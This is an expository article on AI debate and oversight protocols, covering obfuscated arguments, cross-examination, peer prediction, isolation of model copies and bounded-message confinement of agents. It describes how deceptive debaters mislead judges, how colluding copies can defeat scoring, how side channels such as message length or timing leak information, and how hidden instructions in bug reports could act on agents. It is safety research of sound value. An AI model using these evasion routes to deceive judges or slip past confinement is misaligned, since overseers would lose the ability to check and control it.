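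Bob could also name the payment at once, because the 20 binary digits of its number carry the same information as 20 choices between halves. Taking turns helps when the facts aren't already on a list. Suppose the dispute is about a computer calculation with 1,048,576 steps. Alice gives a snapshot of the machine's memory halfway through. If her final result is wrong, either the first half of the calculation doesn't lead to that snapshot, or the second half doesn't lead from it to her result. Bob says which half is wrong, and Alice gives a new snapshot from the middle of that half. After 20 rounds, Alice has written down 20 snapshots instead of a million steps, and she and Bob disagree about a single step, which the judge can redo herself.

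### Calculations too long to write out

The main theoretical result in the 2018 debate proposal by Irving and colleagues is that two debaters can help a judge settle problems whose calculations nobody could write out in full. Computer scientists treat a number of steps as manageable if it is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. A judge who works alone for a manageable time can settle only problems that take a manageable number of steps. With the debaters' help, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

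A calculation that uses only 100 bits of memory might pass through nearly all of that memory's 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, it would run for longer than the universe has existed, but 100 rounds of halving would still narrow the dispute to one step.

The result is guaranteed only under optimal play. Bob has to know which half of the calculation contains an error, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe to run.

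### Counting what the judge reads

Work that is manageable for a computer may still take far more time than a person has. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures only how much the judge reads. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, in the question and the transcript together, in a debate that the honest side can always win. The transcript can be any length, and the judge can choose where to look next based on what she has already read. In the accounts example, she reads 20 bits for Bob's choices and one for whether the last payment is correct, for a total of 21.

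Their most concrete bound applies to questions that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output, he says, doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂(s) bits if the circuit has s gates. She then reads Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs. In total she reads at most

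log₂(s) + 3 bits.

Doubling the size of the calculation therefore adds one bit to what the judge must read. The table shows how long checking would take if each bit took a person one minute.

| Gates in the circuit | Bits the judge reads | Time for the judge | Time to check every gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 23 | 23 minutes | 2 years |
| About a billion | 33 | 33 minutes | 2,000 years |
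| About a trillion | 43 | 43 minutes | 2 million years |

If the answer depends on every one of the n bits in a question, the judge has to read more than log₂(n) bits. Each bit she reads has two possible values, and the value can determine where she looks next. A judge who reads k bits therefore has fewer than 2ᵏ places she could look, and every bit of the question must be among them. For a question of 1,048,576 bits, the minimum is 21, which is the number she reads in the accounts example. A judge who chooses where to look at random, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, still needs to read at least 17.

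For a question of n = 1,000,000 bits, a judge needs at least roughly 20 queries, and harder problems can require more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 are enough however complex the problem, but their own bound is 43 bits if answering the question takes a circuit with n² gates.

Their main theorem shows that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log(n), where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with the help of a short hint that may depend on the question's length but not on its content. Squaring the length of the question therefore only doubles how much a human judge has to read.

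The proof applies the gate trick to the judge's own checking. An ordinary PSPACE debate leaves her a manageable amount to check. Alice writes out every step of the check, Bob disputes one, and the judge reads only that step. Conversely, a judge who reads so few bits can look in only a manageable number of places, so the debaters can leave out everything else, and what remains is in PSPACE/poly.

Nobody has shown that a judge must read much more than the minimum for any problem of practical interest. A proof that the judge needs to read log₂(n) + 6 bits for some problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, would also show that the problem requires circuits with at least 8n gates. The best proofs of that kind reach about 5n gates, and mathematicians have made little progress beyond that for years.

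These numbers do not translate directly into working hours. In the theory, a bit is the answer to a precise question about a formal object, whereas a human expert might need an hour to decide whether a contract clause is ambiguous. The proof also requires Alice to write out the judge's reasoning step by step, which she can do if the judge is a known program but not if the judge is a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges whose workings nobody can inspect and debaters with limited computing power as open problems. They also leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

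### When human answers vary

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which is its least realistic part. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays the same as the task gets longer. One of their examples is a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Normally an expert would have to read the whole draft to rate it. With doubly-efficient debate, she would see a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

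They treat human judgement as a random oracle, a source that answers each question "yes" with some fixed probability, much as a randomly chosen rater would. Suppose Alice claims that a procedure involving such judgements would end in "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. The debate goes through the procedure step by step:

1. Alice states the probability that this step comes out as "yes", given the steps before it.
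2. A random draw settles the step according to her probability. Isolated copies of the two debaters supply the random numbers, so neither side can control the draw.
3. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it and disputes Alice's probability.
4. If Bob stops the debate, the judge samples human answers to that one step and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's probability. Alice loses if the two differ by more than a set margin. Otherwise, Bob loses.
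5. If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step decides it.

For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine helps college students learn and give Alice a plan for reviewing the literature. Alice leaves out one study and states a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters look only at that study. Alice wins if close to 75% of them find such a flaw.

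Errors too small for the judge to detect could add up over many steps. The theorem therefore assumes a limit, K, on how sensitive the procedure is to human answers. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but does not depend on the number of steps.

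A fixed number can still be very large. In the published protocol, if K is 1, the judge draws about 20 million samples to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. These constants were chosen for the proof, not for practical use, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. A single debate also favours the honest side by only 60% to 40%. Taking the majority verdict of 101 debates would raise the honest side's chance of winning to about 98%.

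### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate covers only arguments that a person could check in full given enough time, and it requires Alice to write out the whole argument. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how every part works in enough detail to answer any criticism. In a debate that proceeds by halving, she explains only the parts that Bob disputes.

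But halving fails if Bob can't tell which half is wrong. Alice may break a false claim into parts so that everyone knows one part is false but nobody can find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after such arguments had come up unplanned in debate experiments.

The standard example involves a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no one knows a fast way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to say which. Alice can divide any range he picks into smaller ones. Questioning her wouldn't help, because she doesn't know where the flaw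 is either.

In the accounts example, suppose Bob knows that one payment is wrong but not which one. He would have to guess the correct half 20 times in a row, which has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of happening.

The judge can't fix this by taking Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any true claim that is too long to check.

### Making Alice find the error

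In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond with a protocol in which Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, but doesn't have to identify which part is false. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

The debate continues on that part. Each round is scored by comparing Bob's earlier probability with the one his new estimates imply or, in the last round, with a human judgement. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction, and loses the same amount if she named the wrong one.

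Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% probability of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true part, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, he is off by 1 point. Alice earns almost nothing because she can't find the flaw any better than he can.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't reliably improve on, using a moderate multiple of her computing power. Their software example shows how this might work in practice. A reviewer often can't find the bug in a program but has a fair idea of where bugs are likely, and he can ask for tests. If the programmer's code fails in a way neither of them can identify, the reviewer can give her claims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show that any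 of those probabilities is unreasonable.

This makes things harder for an honest Alice. Suppose all ten parts are true and the claim depends on every one. Bob can still say that exactly one part is false and give each a 90% probability. He then rejects the whole claim, although his probability for each part is only 10 points too low.

The protocol therefore needs Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. If an argument has ten parts that all have to be true, ρ is 10, so a long chain that breaks if any link fails is not stable. An argument from many separate pieces of evidence can be. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn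 the majority, so ρ is 4, and Bob would have to be off by an average of 25 percentage points on those studies to reject the claim.

Alice loses if she can't find a stable argument for a true claim. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims, but instability doesn't help a dishonest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these rejections because the protocol can't distinguish an unstable argument for a true claim from a false argument with a hidden flaw. Alice needs only one stable argument, however, and training would reward her for using it.

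The guarantee has other limits. Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays, and it works only on average over many questions. The bound on his computing power grows roughly eightfold with each extra part, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time, which rules out the large collections of studies in the drug example. The rewards may also be too small to train on. If ρ is 4 and the debate has ten levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of about one four-millionth of the largest possible reward in the final round.

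The first version of the paper also contained a mistake in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found it and joined as authors. They corrected the proof by changing the definition of stability.

### Picking a part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, presents a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which of them are true. Bob first works out ρ for her argument, and if it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters to the conclusion. They continue the debate on that part until a human judge checks a single fact. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which parts are false.

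Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that the claim is true if a majority do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of her 66 papers don't support the claim, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one by picking a paper at random. If she had said 50 papers, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, he can reject that argument as too fragile.

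The chance of catching a false claim falls when the parts have parts of their own. With three levels and ρ = 4, it is at least 1 in 64 per debate. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so the judge can reject a claim as soon as she loses once. Over 191 debates, the chance of catching a false claim reaches 95%. If every claim above the bottom level has 99 parts, the judge checks at most 191 of 970,299 facts.

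Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol offers a guarantee for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask them. In that case, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d checks, where d is the number of levels.

In the accounts example, each round of halving splits the claim into two parts that both have to be true, so ρ is 2, and 20 rounds give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If Bob doesn't know where the mistake is, he and the judge have to check at least 90% of the payments between them to be right 95% of the time. Halving lets the judge check just one payment only because Bob already knows where the mistake is.

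Classical proof systems get much of their power from access to the code of the calculation they check. Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods will carry over to people. They suggest that progress would require some knowledge of how human judgement works, beyond the ability to query it.

### Judges who make mistakes while checking

In these theories, whatever the human answers counts as correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* objects that a person may carry out a check wrongly, and analyses the case where one person questions one model. The forum experiment in which one or two checks made judges less accurate suggests that people and models may also misuse a correct result.

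In the paper's main example, a model proposes a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. The organiser checks requirements at random. If the schedule breaks one requirement, each check has a 1% chance of landing on it. If she carries out 90% of her checks correctly, each check has a 0.9% chance of exposing the problem. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, she would need to make 332 checks, and all of them would have to pass.

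But each check is also a chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. If every slip led to a rejection, a good schedule would have almost no chance of passing 332 checks. So the number of checks has a lower and an upper limit, and sometimes no number satisfies both. In a more favourable example, each check misses a false claim 20% of the time, and the person carries out about 98% of checks correctly. Any number of checks from 2 to 11 then keeps false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%.

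One remedy is to give people smaller checks, on which they make fewer mistakes. The paper compares two ways to verify the product of two large matrices. The reviewer can redo the whole multiplication or run five quick random tests, each with at least a 50% chance of exposing a wrong product. The goal is to accept a false result at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time.

| Review | Accepts a false result, at most | Accepts a true result, at least |
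|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the quick tests meet both targets, but the comparison uses assumed error rates. The full multiplication would also meet both targets if it were somewhat less demanding. Nobody has tested this model on people, but the paper cites a discouraging related experiment from 2020. Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument, and the judges disagreed so much about individual steps that their combined verdicts were unreliable.

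The paper's simulations used models as checkers, without the prescribed tests. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about graduate-level science, it accepted without revision 15% of wrong initial answers and 67% of right ones. On a harder set of questions, asking for details didn't help because Haiku couldn't assess them. It accepted 32% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones.

Debate avoids part of this problem, because a judge who makes one check has only one chance to make a mistake. The 2023 protocol also samples many answers to the disputed step, which averages out random mistakes but not those that most people share. Debate can make these shared mistakes more harmful. Suppose any judge would wrongly reject one particular payment in the accounts. A judge who picked one payment at random would almost never pick that one, but a dishonest Bob who knows about it can direct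 her to it every time and defeat a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when human judgement is wrong on a limited set of questions.

### What a correct debate can convey besides its verdict

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge on other matters. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. He can win honestly by choosing evidence that also points to maintenance, because several true arguments would win and the rules don't favour any of them.

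They measure this effect with conditional mutual information, written

I(Q; V | X).

X is the question under debate, Q is the side issue, and V is everything the judge sees. The measure is the average number of bits by which seeing V reduces uncertainty about Q for someone who already knows X. If Q has two equally likely answers, the uncertainty is one bit, so the measure is 0 if V reveals nothing about Q and 1 if V settles it.

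The measure covers what an observer could infer in principle, whether or not the judge notices. It also doesn't distinguish welcome information from manipulation. A debater who mentions poor maintenance because the city needs to know would score the same as one who mentions it to serve a hidden agenda.

Holland and colleagues apply the measure to doubly-efficient debate. They show that a debater can reveal a little about a side issue in each round while barely changing his chance of winning, and that the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until nothing is left to reveal. At a thousandth of a bit per round, for example, 100 rounds would convey about a tenth of a bit. The result assumes that the steps are uncertain, since the debater has no freedom in a step with only one plausible outcome.

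A proposed consistency check lets the opponent not only dispute a single step but also look back over a window of recent rounds and object that the debater's probabilities have leaned in one direction on average. Honest errors tend to cancel out over many rounds, so with a window of 100 rounds, the check can detect a persistent lean one-tenth the size of the error that the judge would penalise in a single round. In the paper's analysis, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose lean is large enough to detect wins at most once in 150 debates.

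The check takes up some of the time the protocol was meant to save, because the judge has to examine every step in the window instead of one. It also addresses only this type of disclosure and doesn't make the transcript confidential. Holland and colleagues mention shorter debates, less precise statements and restricted access to transcripts as other possible remedies, but each could affect accuracy and would need its own analysis.

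Reading very little also limits the problem, because a judge who reads 23 bits can learn at most 23 bits about anything. That is still enough to single out one possibility among more than eight million. But the limit protects only the judge. If a developer keeps full transcripts for audits or reuses them elsewhere, later readers see everything the debaters wrote.

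## Keeping the models apart from one another

A protocol can also restrict what the models see of each other. In the mildest version, neither debater can read the other's current statement before writing its own. Stricter versions keep two copies of a model apart so that a questioner can compare their answers.

### Who speaks first

With simultaneous turns, each debater can read only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. With sequential turns, the second debater also reads the first debater's statement from the current round before answering it.

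In a three-round debate, debaters who write simultaneously can each answer two of the other's three statements. If they take turns, the second speaker can answer all three of the first speaker's statements, but the first speaker still can't answer the second's last one.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether speaking order sways a judge. Four models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. The second speaker had a significant advantage in sequential debates, so Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns in their 2026 study.

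The extra reply may be only part of the cause. The second speaker's words also come last on the page, and model judges often favour one position in the transcript. In a simultaneous debate, experimenters can counter this by showing the judge the transcript twice, once in each order, as Khan and colleagues did. They cannot do this with a sequential debate, because the second speaker's replies would come before the arguments they answer.

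The 2025 study couldn't show whether the bias makes verdicts less accurate, because its questions had no right answers. Kenton and colleagues compared the two formats on questions that do have right answers and found no significant difference in accuracy. But a bias can leave average accuracy unchanged. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time with simultaneous turns, and sequential turns add 10 percentage points to the second speaker's chance of winning. The judge is then right 90% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 70% when he speaks first, which averages 80%.

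Presentation can sway human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one sequential debate between models about a detective story. When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example with jargon or extra length, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. They used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one model judge. The study can't isolate the effect of speaking order, because it used only four stories and never changed the order within a story.

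*When Order Matters* (2026) instead reports an advantage for the first speaker in groups of models that speak in turn. When a strong model spoke last, it had less influence and the group was less accurate. Those groups settle on a majority answer, so the cause may be conformity, which matters less between opponents.

Since the studies disagree about which speaker benefits, a designer wouldn't know which way to correct the scores. Simultaneous turns avoid the problem, but in Glazer and Rubinstein's example with five reports, the listener made fewer mistakes when one debater replied to the other.

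### Questioning an isolated copy

Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI encountered the order problem in 2019, when they had people debate tricky physics questions. A dishonest debater who went first could break the question down misleadingly and then fill in the parts with true statements.

Making the rules symmetrical didn't stop dishonest debaters from shifting the meaning of a term. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air. A debater could use whichever meaning suited the objection he was answering. The judge couldn't simply rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters also had to explain unfamiliar ideas in about 250 characters.

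In 2020, Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the later arguments, so it can't tailor its answer to the current objection. The questioning takes place outside the transcript, and the debater chooses which answers to show the judge.

Suppose Alice claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports this with two smaller claims: that there are three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. She has an answer to either objection:

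| Bob's objection | Alice's reply | What "between 5 and 10" has to mean |
|---|---|---|
| There is only one prime between 5 and 10 | There are two, 5 and 7 | 5 is included |
| You counted 5 twice | The two ranges don't overlap | 5 is left out |

Before choosing an objection, Bob asks a copy of Alice from the start of the debate whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, he objects that she counted 5 twice. If it says no, he objects that the second range contains only 7. If Alice then switches to the other meaning, he shows the judge the copy's answer.

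Alice gains little by leaving the meaning open. If each of her copies picks one of the two meanings at random, Bob can question five copies, and all five will agree only one time in 16.

In an example this small, Bob could just ask Alice what she means. Cross-examination is more useful when an argument depends on more terms than the debaters have room to define in the transcript.

Cross-examination also has weaknesses. An opponent could look for a question so obscure that even an honest debater's copies would answer it differently. Each debater also benefits from being unpredictable to an opponent that is a copy of it, but consistent with its other copies. Barnes and Christiano suspected that this game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. And cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because a debater who can't find the flaw doesn't know what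 to ask about.

Cross-examination seemed to help in Barnes and Christiano's practice debates, but they had to imitate it because people can't be copied. In one version, the debaters agreed to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the questioner. Four years later, Kenton and colleagues still listed cross-examination among the protocols for future work.

### What separation adds to a proof

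Cross-examination borrows from multi-prover interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In these proofs, a judge questions two or more provers who can't communicate with each other during the questioning. The provers may be far more capable than the judge, and they may all be lying.

For example, suppose Alice falsely claims that three colours are enough to colour a map with 300 borders so that no two neighbouring countries match. If the judge asks only Alice about pairs of neighbours, she can name two different colours each time, because she knows every question so far and can adjust her answers as she goes.

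The judge does better with an isolated copy of Alice. She repeats this test:

1. She picks a border at random and asks Alice for the colours of the two countries on either side.
2. She picks one of those two countries at random and asks the copy for its colour.
3. She rejects the claim if Alice names the same colour twice or if the copy disagrees with Alice.

The copy isn't told which border the judge picked, so it has to answer from one colouring of the whole map. No valid colouring exists, so two neighbouring countries in that colouring must have the same colour. If the judge picks the border between them, Alice has to name two different colours, and at least one of them differs from the copy's. The judge then has at least an even chance of asking the copy about a country where the answers differ.

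Each test therefore has at least a 1 in 600 chance of exposing the lie, and about 1,800 tests raise the chance to 95%. If the claim were true, Alice and her copy could agree on a valid colouring beforehand and pass every test.

Separation thus forces the provers to commit to an answer that neither has written out. The judge could have checked all 300 borders of a given colouring herself, but nobody could write out a colouring for a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries. Testing random borders would also fail on a map that large, because if only one border were bad, the judge would almost never pick it. The general method therefore uses tests that spread any error across many places.

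With one prover, a judge with a manageable amount of time can settle the problems in PSPACE, the same class as in debate. With two separated provers, she can settle those in NEXP, whose solutions may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and computer scientists believe it is much larger.

In theory, cross-examination also extends debate to NEXP. When two debaters narrow down a long calculation by halving it, Alice has to give the judge snapshots of the computer's memory. If the memory is too large to write out, she can only describe it loosely, and many snapshots may fit her description. Bob can ask isolated copies of Alice for individual bits of the snapshot she means, which commits her to one version. The argument assumes that Bob can predict the copies' answers because he is a copy of the same model.

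### Scoring answers against one another

In both of these methods, someone can eventually check either a single step of a calculation or the colours of two neighbours. Economists designed peer prediction for surveys and reviews, where nobody can check any of the answers. Participants answer separately, and each participant's score depends on how well their answer helps to predict someone else's.

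One version scores model A's answer a against model B's answer b by

log₂( P(b | a) / P(b) ).

P(b) is the probability the scorer gave to B's answer before seeing A's, and P(b | a) is the probability afterwards. The score is positive if A's answer made B's less surprising.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Honest answers then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A scorer who expects this gives 0.44 bits for a match and subtracts 0.64 bits for a mismatch.

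| What the two models do | Model A's average score |
|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.10 |
| A answers at random, B honestly | −0.10 |
| A reverses its answers, B is honest | −0.30 |
| Both reverse their answers | 0.10 |
| Both follow the same irrelevant rule | 0.44 |

If B is honest, A does best by being honest too, even though the scorer doesn't know any of the right answers. But the incentive disappears if both models lie in the same way. The score also doesn't distinguish knowledge from any other pattern the models share. If both say "yes" whenever the question has an even number of letters, their answers always match, and they score more than four times as much as honest models.

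*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models. It reports that in experiments the method rewarded truthfulness and resisted deception without a judge stronger than the models. Its theorems cover a model that deceives alone, as in the second and third rows of the table, but not models that collude. The paper leaves collusion as a hard problem for further research.

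### What isolation has to mean

All three methods assume that the separated models can't exchange messages while they answer. Doubly-efficient debate makes the same assumption when it draws random numbers from isolated copies. The methods differ in what happens if the models planned a lie together beforehand:

| Method | Models agree on a false story beforehand | Models exchange messages while answering |
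|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | The story stays fixed, so the opponent can attack it | They can change the story together |
| Multi-prover proof | The judge's tests still expose it | They can fit their answers to each other |
| Peer prediction | They can score as well as honest models or better | The same |

Multi-prover proofs still work when the provers plan in advance, because the judge checks each answer against the facts of the problem as well as against the other prover's answers. Cross-examination still works as long as the opponent can find the flaw in the prepared story. Peer prediction compares the answers only with each other, so an agreement made long before the first question can defeat it.

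Copies of one model have the same training, so they may make the same mistake or settle on the same lie without communicating. Suppose again that two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same errors, they always agree, and their answer is right 80% of the time, the same as for one model alone.

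A designer who wants independent errors could use models from different developers, although models trained on similar text may still share misconceptions. The designer can't do this for cross-examination, which works only if the copy being questioned holds the same views as the original debater.

Isolation can also fail if the models find a side channel, a way to pass information outside the permitted messages. Two copies that each answer one question in text and then shut down have few side channels, while agents working on long tasks with software tools may have many. A protocol that depends on isolation therefore needs evidence that the isolation holds, especially if the models would score better by breaking it.

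### What a fixed-size message can guarantee

Complete isolation isn't always practical, because some tasks require models to pass information to one another. In those cases, a designer can try to limit how much they pass.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs AI agents and can divide work between them in this way. In one example, a private agent can read a project's source code and experiment logs but can't use the internet. A second agent, the researcher, can search scientific papers but can't read anything from the project. The two communicate only by mail. The private agent might ask about recent advances in a technique, and the researcher would reply with a summary.

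The aim is to keep the source code from leaking, even if someone hijacks the researcher. Let S be the private source, M everything the private agent sends, E everything the researcher sends to the outside world, and Z the information that is already public. If the researcher can learn about S only through M, and M always has a fixed length of k bytes, then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

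The first term is the conditional mutual information that Holland and colleagues use to measure what a debate reveals about a side issue. Here it measures how much the researcher's outgoing traffic reveals about the source. Reading the formula from left to right:

- The researcher can't reveal more about the source than it received, however much it sends.
- The mail can't reveal more about the source than the total information it contains, which is its entropy, H.
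- A string of k bytes has 8k bits, so it can't contain more information than that.

If the private agent sends 200 bytes in total, it can leak at most 1,600 bits, which is one part in 50,000 of a 10-megabyte project (80 million bits). The limit applies to all the messages together, since ten 200-byte messages could leak ten times as much.

Both conditions are hard to meet. If the private agent can vary the length of its messages, the length carries information. So does the timing of each message, and choosing among 1,024 possible moments adds 10 bits. Any file that both agents can see is another route for information. Eisenach and colleagues point out that the agents' permissions don't prove that such routes are closed, and that the software doesn't yet enforce a limit on how much information gets through.

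They also describe a tighter version in which the private agent only chooses from a menu. A choice among 256 options carries at most 8 bits, whatever the agent has read. This works only if the researcher understands the options without help from the private data.

The same idea can protect an agent from what it reads. Suppose an agent has to act on bug reports that anyone can write, and some contain hidden instructions. A separate agent with no permissions reads each report and answers a question about it with "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the first agent sees only that answer. Each report can then pass at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6) to the first agent. The limit doesn't make the answer correct, as Eisenach and colleagues note, and a malicious report can still cause a wrong "no".

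A limit on information also isn't a limit on harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that capable agents can spend a tiny allowance on the most damaging fact available. A single bit can reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. If both agents already understand which fact matters, the sender doesn't have to explain what the bit refers to. On his account, a limit on message size protects against harm only if at least one of these holds:

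- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak.
- The agents have too little in common to settle on a harmful fact without discussing it.
- The limit is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact.

The second is hard to meet with copies of one model, which share all their training. The third fails whenever leaking a single yes or no is enough to cause harm, unless the limit is below one bit. Better monitoring may not restore the guarantee either, because Schroeder de Witt expects growing capability to help agents coordinate more than it helps their monitors. His note gives an argument but no experiments. He accepts that ordinary size limits work when the harm depends on leaking a large part of a record.

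One bit of information can be enough to defeat the purpose of cross-examination. Suppose Bob raises his objection about the primes first and questions a copy of Alice afterwards. If the copy learned which of the two objections he had chosen, it could give the meaning that suits Alice's reply. The 1,600-bit limit that keeps nearly all of a project's source code private wouldn't prevent this.

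## Checkers that do not see the answer they check

A language model that reads an answer before checking it tends to repeat the answer's mistakes. It may copy the answer, or assume the answer is right because it is fluent. A blinded checker never sees the answer, so it can do neither. Most experiments with blinded checkers aim to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements in a model's output.

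### What copying costs

If two checkers each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions.

If the second checker instead copies the first checker half the time, it is still wrong on 20% of questions overall. But when the first checker is wrong, the second is wrong with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Both are therefore wrong on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of questions.

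| | Independent | Copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both are wrong | 4% | 12% |
| The second catches the first's mistake | 80% | 40% |
| The second objects to a correct answer | 20% | 10% |
| An answer they agree on is right | 94% | 86% |

Someone who doesn't know the right answers might prefer the copier, because it disagrees half as often.

The damage grows with the length of a task. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Verifier*, consider a task with T steps. Each step goes wrong with probability ε, and the checker misses a mistake with probability δ. If the checker never objects to a correct step and the model fixes every mistake it catches, all the steps end up right with probability

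(1 − εδ)ᵀ.

With ten steps and a 20% error rate per step, the chance that no error remains is 11% without a checker, 28% with the copier (δ = 0.6) and 66% with the independent checker (δ = 0.2). The verifier that Sun and colleagues built reads all the reasoning so far, so its δ includes any tendency to go along with what it reads.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own facts in four steps:

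1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the claims in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft, taking these answers into account.

In one example, a model asked for politicians born in New York lists Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each was born, it correctly answers Chicago and Boston. In experiments with Llama 65B, an early open model, only about 17% of the names the model listed were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly.

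The researchers varied what the model could see in the third step. In one version, it answered the questions with the draft still in the prompt. In another, it answered them all in a new prompt without the draft. In a third, it answered each question in a separate prompt, so it couldn't see its other answers either.

The four tasks were listing people by profession and birthplace, listing members of Wikipedia categories, answering factual questions that have several answers, and writing biographies. For the two list tasks, the table gives precision, the share of listed items that are right. For biographies, it gives the share of facts that an automatic fact-checker could support.

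| Task | No check | Draft in view | Draft hidden, one prompt | Draft hidden, separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Wikipedia categories | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Several answers (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 | not tested | 0.48 |
| Biographies | 55.9% | 60.8% | not tested | 63.7% |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The task of listing people had only 56 questions. With the draft in view, the model kept about 78 names in total, of which 23 were right. With the draft hidden and a single prompt, it kept about 59, of which 21 were right. That difference could easily be due to chance. On every task except Wikipedia categories, asking verification questions at all helped more than hiding the draft did.

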